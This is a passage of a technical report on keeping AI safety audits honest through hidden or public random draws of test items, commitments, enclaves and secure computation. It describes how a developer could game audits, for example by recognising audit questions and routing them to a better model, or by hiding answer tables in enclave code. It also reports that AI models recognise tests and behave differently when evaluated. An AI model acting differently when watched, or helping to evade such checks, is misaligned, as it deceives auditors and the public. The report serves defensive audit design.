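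An exact comparison fails if the auditor changes even a comma, but the developer can search by meaning instead. Spiesberger and colleagues did this to find semantic duplicates, using a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Processing 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight processors. At that rate, the 200-megabyte pool would take about two minutes.

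Stored answers would look suspicious to an auditor who read them closely. A more careful developer could instead have the program respond to a match by giving the model more time or passing the question to a stronger, more expensive model. On a safety test, the program could add an instruction to be cautious. A real model would then produce the answers, but not the one that customers use. To rule this out, the auditor has to check what software is answering its questions.

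Models can also recognise tests without any help from the developer. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs that the model believed it was being tested and let that belief shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these figures and objects that Anthropic published little about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

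Hiding the draw can't help with this, because a model that responds to signs of a test is reacting to the style of the question, which is the same whether or not the auditor drew that item. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to notice this reaction. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

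### When announcing the test works better

Economists have asked whether examiners should say in advance what a test will cover. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares the problem to deterring speeding, where police can hide or announce their locations.

Suppose the police can watch 5 of a road's 100 stretches, speeding along a stretch is worth $20 to a driver, and the fine is $200. If the police hide, speeding on a stretch costs an average of $10 in fines, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down on those five stretches. With a fine of $1,000, hiding works better, because the average cost of speeding on a stretch rises to $50 and drivers slow down along the whole road.

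Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on how hard learning is and how expensive monitoring is. For students who find learning hard, the examiner should announce exactly what the test requires, because incentives spread over a whole syllabus are too weak to motivate them. A vaguer standard works better for more able students.

The same reasoning applies to an audit. Suppose the pool consists of 10,000 known tricks for getting dangerous help out of a model, and properly blocking one trick costs the developer $1,000. With a hidden draw, blocking a trick is worth $200 to the developer, so it blocks none. If the auditor announced which 200 tricks it would try, blocking each would be worth $10,000, and the developer would block all 200. A regulator could get all 10,000 blocked by keeping the draw hidden and raising the stakes to more than $100,000 per percentage point, but it may not have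 the power to raise them that far.

Announcing the items makes sense in this case because each blocked trick makes the model safer, even if the developer blocked it only to pass the test. Memorising the answer to a mathematics problem has no such benefit. An auditor should consider announcing items when each one is a requirement in itself, and should hide them when they are a sample of a wider ability.

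Truong and colleagues review other theoretical work, most of which supports some secrecy. In strategic classification, people change their own features, at a cost, to get a better result from a classifier. Braverman and Garg showed in 2020 that the classifier needs some randomness to best balance accuracy against the cost of these changes. Truong and colleagues compare this with a hidden test set that changes between submissions, so the same model can get different scores.

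Ghalme and co-authors showed in 2021 that keeping a classifier secret can also make it less accurate, particularly when its designer doesn't know what the people it judges believe about it. A random draw largely avoids this problem if the auditor publishes its sampling rule, because the developer then knows that every item has a 1 in 50 chance of counting, and the auditor knows that the developer knows it.

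It remains unclear whether hiding the draw improves the developer's model. In Ederer and co-authors' model, an agent facing uncertainty spreads its effort over every measure. Here the measures are 10,000 items that the developer can read, so a developer who does the same would tune to the whole pool.

### Larger pools and generated items

Enlarging the pool would make tuning more expensive. With a million items instead of 10,000, correcting a missed item would be worth only $2 to the developer in the example. The cryptography would still be manageable. At the speeds given earlier for Chu and Tzeng's second scheme, the developer could lock the pool in about a minute and a half of computing and send the resulting 20 gigabytes in about 27 minutes. But training costs perhaps less than $3 an item, so even this pool would only bring the developer close to breaking even, and it wouldn't deter a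 developer who recognises items with a program.

Having people write a million good items would cost too much, so most would have to come from a generator, a program that fills templates with new numbers or names. This defeats plain memorisation, since Schaeffer and colleagues' models collapsed on problems with changed numbers, but it doesn't prevent shallow generalisation. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on rewritten MuSR stories that shared the logic of the originals, and scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, as much as with the original stories. A developer that owns the generator can produce as much practice material as it likes.

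If the developer gives the auditor the generator, the auditor can create its own secret test items and doesn't need oblivious transfer. If the developer keeps the generator, the auditor still needs oblivious transfer to draw from its output, but the developer has an ideal tool for tuning to the whole pool.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that their makers refresh continuously, or that sample items from a growing pool. An auditor could compare a model's scores on older items with its scores on items added after training ended. This works only if someone other than the developer writes the new items and withholds them until training ends, because a developer knows its own items before it adds them.

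### Fresh items for comparison

An auditor can also test for tuning directly by writing 200 fresh items on the same subjects as the 200 drawn ones and giving the model both sets. If the model scores 80% on the drawn items and 60% on the fresh ones, the developer should explain the gap. Drawing from the pool was supposed to avoid the expense of writing good items, but writing 200 costs much less than writing 10,000.

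The comparison is fair only if both sets are equally hard. Otherwise, an auditor who writes slightly harder fresh items would accuse an honest developer. The auditor can estimate the difference in difficulty with open-weight models, which it can run on its own computers without sending either set to anyone. Suppose several such models, built without access to the pool, average 55% on the draw and 50% on the fresh items. The fresh items are then about 5 points harder. If the developer's model scores 75% on the draw and 60% on the fresh items, about 10 points of the 15-point drop need another explanation.

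Chance also affects both scores. For a model that answers a share p of such items correctly, the standard error of its score on k random items is √(p(1 − p)/k). With p = 0.6 and k = 200, this is √(0.24/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A model that answers 60% of such items correctly will therefore score between about 53% and 67% in 95 audits out of 100. The 0.8 points that a developer gains by tuning to 200 random items would be too small to distinguish from this variation.

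The difference between scores on two independent sets of 200 items varies more, because the variances add. Its standard error is √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points. To accuse an honest developer no more than once in 40 audits, the auditor should ignore gaps of less than 9.6 points. With that threshold, it would catch a developer who had inflated its score by 5 points only 17% of the time. The table gives the inflation an auditor would detect in 80% of audits, with the threshold set the same way.

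| Items in each set | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Inflation detected in 80% of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 9 points |
| 1,500 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points | 5 points |

Larger sets take more work to write, and they also weaken the protection from the hidden draw. If an auditor draws 1,500 items from 10,000, tuning to the whole pool takes only about 7 times as much work as tuning to the draw, instead of 50 times. Writing more fresh items without enlarging the draw reduces the standard error of the difference, but not below the 3.5 points that come from the draw.

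Rewording the drawn items takes less work and is more precise. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test in which models answer each item in its original wording and in a paraphrase that requires the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both versions, while one that memorised the published text should do better on the original. The test also avoids a problem with comparing different models, since newer ones tend to be both more capable and more exposed to old tests.

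Comparing each item with its own paraphrase reduces sampling noise. Suppose rewording makes an honest model miss 5% of the items it had answered correctly and correctly answer another 5% it had missed, with both percentages taken over all items. With 200 items, the standard error of the difference is then √(0.10/200), or 2.2 percentage points, less than half of what it is with separate fresh items. However, the developer can train on paraphrases too, and the model would then do well on both versions, so the auditor would see no gap.

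An auditor can use fresh items to catch a developer who trained on paraphrases, unless the gains spread to those items too. On MuSR, scores on the untouched half rose as much as on the half used for training, so an auditor who wrote new items in the same style would have found almost no difference. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a control benchmark, a different test from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. If the target score rises and the control score doesn't, shallow generalization is a likely explanation, but not a proven one, because two tests from the same field never require exactly the same skills.

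*Contamination Inflates Scores* also found that contamination rarely changes the ranking of models. This is somewhat reassuring for public benchmarks, which every developer may have seen, but less so for an audit that tests whether one model passes a fixed threshold or compares the pool's owner with competitors who have never seen the pool.

Chance can also inflate a score without any tuning if the developer may try more than once. Truong and colleagues mention reports that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and published only the strongest. If a developer submitted 27 equally good versions of a model to an auditor who drew a new set of 200 items for each, the best score would be about 7 points above the model's true level on average. Hiding the draws would not reduce this inflation, so the auditor should limit the number of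 attempts or publish every score.

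## Freezing the model before the draw

An auditor needs to hide its draw only while the developer can still change the model. If the developer freezes the model before the draw, it gains nothing from knowing all 200 item numbers. Buchsbaum and colleagues make the same point about fresh tests, which a developer cannot fit its model to because they don't exist until it has submitted the model.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a protocol called commit-sample-prove. The developer publishes a commitment to its model. The auditor then samples test data and sends it to the developer, who proves in zero knowledge that the committed model does well on it.

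They also show that a developer who sees the test before committing to a model can pass the audit with a bad one, by training on each test point with its correct label and on near neighbours with wrong labels. In one such attack, a model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly open to such attacks. Several didn't specify whether the developer had to commit before seeing the test.

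### A public draw, step by step

For the pool of 10,000 items, the simpler procedure would run as follows.

1. The developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the pool and a commitment to its model.
2. Both sides publish a rule for turning a future public random number into 200 item numbers.
3. The random number appears, and anyone can compute the draw.
4. The developer sends the auditor the 200 items, with the hashes that tie each one to the root.
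5. The auditor tests the model immediately.

The commitment in step 1 has to cover everything that affects the answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a useful list for a system that proves which model produced a response. The list includes the weights in the number format used, the software that splits text into tokens, hidden prompts, and the rules for sampling tokens and for stopping. Because the committed data may be guessable, the developer should add a long random string before hashing.

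The random number can come from a randomness beacon, a public service that releases fresh random values on a schedule. The US standards agency NIST runs one, and according to its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the aims include preventing auditors from biasing selections and the people they audit from knowing them in advance. Each release, called a pulse, contains 512 random bits with a timestamp and a signature, and anyone can look up old pulses.

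Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, explain how to sample from a pulse so that others can check the result. The user first writes a statement that names the beacon, the exact pulse, the set to sample from, the sample size, the program that will do the sampling, and what happens if the beacon fails. In the audit, this statement would also contain the developer's two commitments. Let H be its hash, R the output of the pulse, and ‖ the joining of two strings. The seed is

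Z = hash(H ‖ R).

The program hashes Z with a counter to get as many 512-bit numbers as it needs. It divides each one by 10,000 and adds one to the remainder to get an item number. On average, about two of the first 200 item numbers repeat an earlier one, so the program continues until it has 200 different ones.

The developer must commit before the pulse is generated. Otherwise, it could keep changing the random string in its commitment, which changes H, until the draw suited its model. The auditor must also accept only one commitment, since a developer that had committed to several versions could wait for the draw and then enter the one that did best.

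A beacon's operator might leak a pulse early or choose it. Kelsey and colleagues reduce this risk by combining two beacons. Each pulse contains a commitment to a random value that the beacon reveals in its next pulse, so neither beacon can choose its value after seeing the other's. The combined seed is unpredictable if at least one beacon is honest. Another option is drand, a beacon run by the League of Entropy consortium. Cloudflare explains that anyone can check drand's output against the group's collective public key.

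The two sides could also make the draw with a joint coin toss. The auditor commits to a random string, the developer replies with its own, and the auditor opens the commitment. The exclusive-or of the two strings is random if either side chose its string at random. The auditor sees the result first and might refuse to open the commitment if it dislikes the draw, so the rules should count a refusal as a failure by the auditor.

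A public draw has several advantages over oblivious transfer. The developer sends about 4 megabytes instead of 200. The auditor never receives the other 9,800 items, even in encrypted form, so it can't save them for a future quantum computer to decrypt. If an item turns out to be gibberish, the auditor can complain at once, because the developer already knows which items the auditor holds.

Because oblivious transfer hides the auditor's choices, an auditor could pick the items it expects to be hardest and call them random. To rule this out, it could commit to a secret string before the public random pulse, derive its draw from the string and the pulse together, and open the commitment once secrecy no longer matters. Outsiders could then check that the draw was fair.

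### Three timelines

Whether a hidden draw protects the score better than a public one depends on when the developer can last change the model. Suppose that, before the version under test is final, the developer of the model that solves 60% of the pool has time to make it memorise 40 items it would otherwise miss. The table is for a developer who keeps to the frozen model and does not learn a hidden draw from the transfer or from earlier tests.

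| Timeline | Expected score, public draw | Expected score, hidden draw |
|---|---|---|
| One test, with the draw after the freeze | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Draw made before the model is finished | 80% | 60.4% |
| Draw from an earlier test reused on a new version | 80% | 60.4% |

In the first timeline, the developer must choose its 40 items before anyone knows the draw, so the draw includes 0.8 of them on average. Oblivious transfer adds no protection for the score here.

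In the second, the auditor might draw in January and test a model that the developer finishes in June. The auditor could postpone the draw until then, but some audits need the items early. The auditor may want experts to check the reference answers, people to attempt the tasks for comparison, or engineers to set up simulated computer networks. An auditor who wants to follow a model's progress during training has to test it before it is final. In these cases, oblivious transfer is worth the trouble because a public draw would give the developer months to tune the model to the drawn items.

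The third timeline is probably the most common, because developers release new versions often. The auditor could make a fresh public draw for each version. A developer that had memorised the 80 missed items from the last draw would then gain only 0.8 percentage points on average, since a new draw of 200 contains each of them with probability 1/50.

After ten fresh draws, however, the auditor would hold about 1,800 different items instead of 200, which a developer with dangerous items may not accept. Fresh draws also make comparisons between versions less precise, because each draw adds its own sampling noise.

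Reusing a hidden draw avoids both problems, but only if testing the first version doesn't show the developer which items the auditor holds. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses test data that the developer has largely learned. Repeated scores can also reveal something about a draw.

### Whether the frozen model is the one that answers

A commitment fixes a file, but if the auditor reaches the model through the developer's interface, the developer can publish that file's hash and run a different model. With a public draw, it could tune the other model to the 200 items after the pulse, which would defeat the purpose of freezing the model first. Testing within minutes of the pulse leaves little time for this. A hidden draw leaves even less, because the developer first sees each question when the auditor submits it. Neither quick testing nor a hidden draw prevents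 the developer from switching to a model it had already tuned to the whole pool.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model behind the interface is the one in the company's safety report. In its GPT-5 report, OpenAI names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without saying which of the dated versions offered through the interface, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", were tested. Anthropic came closest, with evaluations of a fixed, named version, but outsiders still have to take its word that this version answers their requests.

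Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users without a corresponding public disclosure. Many such changes leave the weights untouched, so a hash of the weights alone would not detect them. For example, a company can edit the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), retrain a filter, give the model less computing time, or route some questions to a different model.

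A model's name also doesn't reliably identify what is being served. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Microsoft's Azure serves OpenAI's models with a content filter, on by default, that OpenAI's own interface lacks. The hosting company Replicate labels models better, identifying each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available, but users still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

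Researchers outside the providers have found many apparent model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. For more than four months, researchers sent each endpoint an hourly request for a single token and the probabilities behind it. They compared each day's values with the next day's and flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might expect to be stable.

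Some providers don't reveal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two outputs, because a tiny change to the model can noticeably shift that balance. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and the researchers ran it on 131 endpoints. They also mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompts of Grok, the chatbot on X.

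An auditor could use such a method to check that an endpoint behaved the same before the pulse and during the test. But a developer could divert the test questions and leave the monitoring prompts alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a similar trick benchmark evasion. The provider recognises likely audit questions and sends them to the genuine model, while ordinary customers get a cheaper one.

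### Checking individual answers

An auditor with its own copy of the committed weights can compare the answers with what that model would produce. Small differences are hard to detect from the text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from their compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing.

*API-TAIL* (2026) offers a stronger text-based test. It measures how improbable each response is under the claimed model, adjusts for the sampling temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain extreme. This helps separate honest differences in settings, which shift most responses together, from answers written by another model. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test usually detected a provider that had replaced 10% of its answers. It flagged honest endpoints in at most 7% of audits.

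The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. In that case it never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. A copy of the committed model tuned to 200 items would probably be even harder to detect.

If the provider also shares the random seed it used for sampling, the auditor can rerun the model and compare the tokens directly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that 5,000 to 10,000 tokens are enough to detect most wrong settings this way. A more sensitive version compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Both methods need the weights, which a developer with a closed model won't give to most auditors. An auditor that does get them can hash the file and run the test on its own computers.

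For closed models, the alternative is a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes proving a benchmark score without revealing the weights, then checking a hash of the weights when customers use the model. This would connect the audit to both the commitment and the product. However, the proofs are slow to produce. Song cites an efficient system whose proofs take 71 to 93 times as long per processor as a fast server needs just to read the prompt. That system also proves a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, so its results can differ from those of the model customers use.

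Checking a random part of the calculation takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value, and the verifier follows a random path back from the output to the input, checking each step against the committed weights. Song applies random checks to models running in their normal number formats and includes hidden prompts in the commitment. Proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, 200 responses would take 25 hours, and leading models are far larger.

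Song's guarantee also suits customers better than auditors. With the default settings, a provider can replace just under half the tokens in a response and still pass. That check is strict enough to catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model. But a developer could let the committed model write 500 tokens of reasoning and then change the one token that gives the final answer. Song says explicitly that the system does not protect against such small changes. An auditor who relies on these proofs should therefore check that the reasoning supports the answer, or use an enclave to establish which software ran.

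### Tuning before the freeze

Even perfect proof that the committed model gave the answers would not show how the developer made that model. A developer that tuned it to all 10,000 items before publishing its hash keeps the full benefit of that tuning, whether the draw is public or hidden. Proving that the training followed the agreed procedure doesn't solve this either, because in the attack by Luck and colleagues, the developer follows the procedure and cheats only through the data.

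An auditor would therefore need evidence about the data as well. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that the developer record commitments to the model's weights and data during training, so that others can later check any fragment of the data against the record. An auditor could use this to confirm that a particular batch was free of pool items. To confirm this for the whole training set, the auditor would have to search all the data, which the developer wants to keep private, and could still miss reworded items.

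Dates are simpler evidence. If outside writers produce the pool of test items after the developer has committed to its model, the developer can't have tuned the model to those items. But a developer that writes the items itself could still try each one on the finished model and keep those it gets right.

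## Putting the drawn items to the model without revealing them

Oblivious transfer no longer protects the draw when the auditor puts its 200 decrypted items to the model. Auditors usually send items through an interface that runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can compare each one with the 10,000 in its pool and record the matches. By the end of the test, the developer can identify the whole draw, even though it learned nothing about it from the transfer.

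If the model is frozen and the auditor uses the draw only once, the developer learns the drawn items too late to raise the score. But if the auditor planned to test the next version on the same items, the developer will already know them.

The developer can also accidentally tune the next version to the drawn items. If it trains later models on conversations from its interface, the 200 drawn items enter the training data again and the other 9,800 don't. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of those papers, the researchers may have leaked test data through interfaces whose terms let the provider train on it. This data included about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

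### Why decoys don't hide the draw

An auditor might try to hide its 200 items among decoys, but it has few good ones. Oblivious transfer kept it from getting the other pool items, and the developer can see that questions from other sources aren't in its pool. Rewording the drawn items helps little, since the developer can search by meaning. Sending the questions from ordinary customer accounts, a few a day, only gives the developer more traffic to search. Customers would hardly ever type a pool item by chance, so nearly every match would come from the auditor.

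The auditor could instead draw extra items as decoys. Suppose it draws 1,000, puts them all to the model and secretly scores only 200. The developer then knows the 1,000 but not which 200 count, so to gain 20 points on the next version it has to memorise 200 answers. It would need only 40 if it knew the 200, and 2,000 if the draw were fully hidden. This partial protection requires the auditor to obtain 800 more of the developer's items and leave their answers unscored, although scoring them would have cut the standard error from 3.5 points to 1.5.

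### Whom the auditor has to trust

Since the auditor can't disguise the questions, it has to keep the developer from reading them. Rajore and colleagues built a system that supports five ways of running a private test. The table shows these five ways, adapted to the draw.

| Where the model answers the items | Whom the auditor trusts to hide the draw | Whom the developer trusts to protect the weights |
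|---|---|---|
| The developer's interface | The developer | Nobody |
| The auditor's machines | Nobody | The auditor |
| A third party's machines | The third party | The third party |
| An enclave | The chip maker and the cloud provider | The chip maker and the cloud provider |
| Secure computation | Nobody, if both sides follow the protocol | Nobody, if both sides follow the protocol |

An auditor who uses the developer's interface has to rely on the developer's promise to keep no logs. Writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outside tests confidential. Bucknall and colleagues are less confident. Some developers offer "zero data retention" to certain customers, but it isn't clear whether external evaluators get it, or whether anyone could verify that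 the developer complies.

Verification would be even harder for a hidden draw, because the developer already has the questions and only needs to keep 200 item numbers, which fit into 350 bytes. An auditor willing to rely on a promise could just as well have sent the developer the item numbers and asked it to sign a promise not to tune to them.

Evaluators can't easily insist on anything better. External evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. The law may change this. Starting in January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

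Running the model on the auditor's own machines hides the draw completely, because the questions never leave those machines. For a closed model, the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark. A developer that won't give an auditor 9,800 test items is even less likely to hand over its model.

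If the developer publishes the weights but keeps its test items private, the auditor can download the model, draw 200 items by oblivious transfer and test every new version on them without the developer seeing any of the questions it asks. This is probably the best use of the protocol, because keeping the draw secret requires no equipment beyond the computers needed to run the model. The developer can learn about the draw only from the results the auditor reports.

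A neutral third party could receive the weights from the developer and the items from the auditor. Bucknall and colleagues think this would be politically difficult, because the developer would give up some control and both sides would have to agree that the third party was unbiased. If they did agree, oblivious transfer would be unnecessary, because the third party could act as Charlie, take the whole pool, and choose the 200 items itself.

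*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a machine learning model that both sides trust as the intermediary for tasks that cryptography can't yet handle. In an audit, such a model might grade essays or long proofs without showing them to either side. The two sides would still have to confirm that the model they trust is the one running.

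### Secure computation

Secure computation removes the need for an intermediary. In a simple version with three servers, each side splits every secret number into three random shares and gives one to each server. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 10, the number 7 might become 5, 9 and 3, which add up to 17 and so leave a remainder of 7. One share alone reveals nothing about the 7. To add two secrets, each server adds its own shares, but to multiply or compare secrets, the servers have to exchange messages.

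Buchsbaum and colleagues tried a more robust protocol of this kind in 2018. Their model predicted the return on a loan from 48 facts about the borrower, using 32 decision trees with 16 leaves each. Three rented servers applied it to a borrower's data in 15.4 seconds, and interaction between the servers took 13.5 of those seconds. Each server exchanged about 125 megabytes with the others.

Their protocol withstands one server that cheats in any way, but not two that collude. In an audit, the developer and the auditor could run one server each, and they would need an independent operator for the third.

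The loan model was tiny. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 yes-or-no splits, so all 32 trees together make at most 480 comparisons. A language model with 7 billion weights does billions of multiplications for every token it processes.

Rajore and colleagues used EzPC, a two-party system for secure computation, to measure how much time and data transfer this takes. Their largest test used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and texts of 100 tokens. Running the model normally took 0.053 seconds per text. Secure computation took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long, on two machines with an H100 graphics processor each and a 24-gigabit-per-second connection. For a test set of 5,153 texts, the two machines would have to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes, or 39 gigabytes per text.

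At that rate, 200 short items would take 41 minutes and 7.7 terabytes. Sending that much data over the 100-megabit connection assumed earlier would take a week. If time and data grow in proportion to length, 200 questions of 5,000 tokens each would take 34 hours and almost 400 terabytes on the fast connection, not counting the time and data needed for long answers. Rajore and colleagues call the overhead "tractable" and note that such protocols use less communication every year. That description is fair for short multiple-choice questions and small models, but leading models are much larger than Llama 2.

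EzPC is also only secure against semi-honest parties, and it assumes that both sides know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. Some protocols withstand malicious parties, but the most efficient systems in 2024 did not. Secure computation works on whatever weights the developer supplies, so the auditor still needs a commitment to check that they are the right ones.

If secure computation is practical for the two sides, they could use it to draw the items too. The developer would enter its item pool and model weights, the auditor would enter 200 item numbers, and the computation would reveal only the score. The auditor wouldn't have to protect the items, but it couldn't notice trivial questions or wrong reference answers because it would never see them.

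### How an enclave hides the items

An enclave is much faster because the chip computes on unencrypted data and encrypts only what it stores in memory. In Rajore and colleagues' tests, it slowed Llama 2 by 1%, from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds per text. BERT, a much smaller language model, ran 18% slower, but the difference was only a quarter of a millisecond.

Trask and colleagues describe two guarantees that an enclave gives a cloud customer. Privacy means the cloud provider can't read the customer's data. Veracity means the provider can't secretly run a different program from the one the customer asked for.

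Both depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. For privacy, the chip creates a new encryption key whenever an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. For veracity, the chip derives a signing key from the secret numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. As the enclave starts, the system hashes each layer of software, from the firmware to the application, before running it. The chip then produces a signed report of the hashes, called an attestation.

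Before sending its data, the customer gives the enclave a fresh random number to include in the report, so the provider can't reuse an old report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The customer encrypts its data with this key, and only the matching private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.

A hash is informative only if the customer knows which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical file, and so the same hash. The chip's lowest software layers are closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer on them. Researchers have found weaknesses in several generations of enclave hardware, so an auditor also has to trust that the chip it uses has no serious flaw.

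These guarantees protect one customer against a cloud provider. An audit has two customers, the developer and the auditor, and each needs protection from the other. If both know all the software in the enclave, each can check that the software releases only the score. But the developer usually wants to hide parts of the code that runs its model, and the auditor may want to hide how it grades.

Trask and colleagues let each side black out the secret parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. Model code consists largely of standard operations from public libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which can't send data anywhere. A program called syft-restrict checks the blacked-out code against the list. The auditor can then approve code it can't read, because nothing in that code can send the test items out.

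An auditor using an enclave should also hide the lengths of its items. Encryption conceals the text of a message but not its size, and the developer knows how long each of its 10,000 items is. If the auditor sent 200 separate messages, the developer could match many of them to items in the pool by length alone. Sending the items as a single file, padded to a size that doesn't depend on the draw, prevents this. The enclave should likewise return the answers together, since a long answer could also identify its question.

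### The 2026 pilot

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind let AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test one of its models this way. The software, PySyft, came from the nonprofit OpenMined. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps.

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its test items and grading code.
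2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This lets it turn the enclave off but gives it no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real code, with parts blacked out if necessary, and its model or test items.
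6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to the side or sides they chose when submitting it.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its generation. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

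The enclave ran on a machine in Google's cloud with Intel processors that encrypt their memory and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them, decrypted the model's responses itself, and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators didn't see the weights.

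MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements. The pilot shows that the method can work for a commercial model, but nobody published a safety score, so outsiders can't compare the pilot's results with those of an ordinary test. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

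Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing Nvidia rather than their own measurements. They consider legal agreements and code review the main burdens. An earlier trial supports this. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for secret material. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

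The 2026 pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Rewriting Gemini to use only functions from public libraries would have taken too much work, so some of Google's private code remained. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of that code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders also can't reproduce the operating system that Google supplies for its enclaves, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

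This last limitation matters most for a dispute between an auditor and a developer. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model under test, and vouched for the enclave's software. It could in principle have vouched for altered software that revealed the prompts. There is no sign that it did, but Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" depends partly on trusting Google.

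An auditor could reduce this dependence by choosing a cloud provider with no stake in the result. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation. Developers might object to sending their best weights to a competitor's data centre, even if the weights were encrypted. The trial also used a model that fits on one graphics processor, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters with encrypted connections.

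The uninspected code would be a bigger problem for an audit with drawn items than it was for AVERI. Google had never seen AVERI's prompts, so it couldn't have written a program to recognise them. But a developer that owns the pool could hide all 10,000 questions and answers in the code or data it sends to the enclave. The program could then look up the answers to drawn items without sending anything out, so the list of approved functions wouldn't stop it. The auditor would need to check that the code only runs the committed model.

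Government interest in the method is growing. In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards.

### Drawing answers along with the items

The other 9,800 items in the pool are the best decoys for the 200 drawn items, and the developer, rather than the auditor, can put them to the model. This suggests an audit in which the auditor never sends the model a question. No published protocol appears to do this for language models, so the steps and calculations below are original to this report. The closest precedent is the fairness audit by Godinot and colleagues, in which the auditor secretly reads some of a company's recorded answers.

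1. The developer commits to its model.
2. It runs the model on all 10,000 items and attaches each answer to its item.
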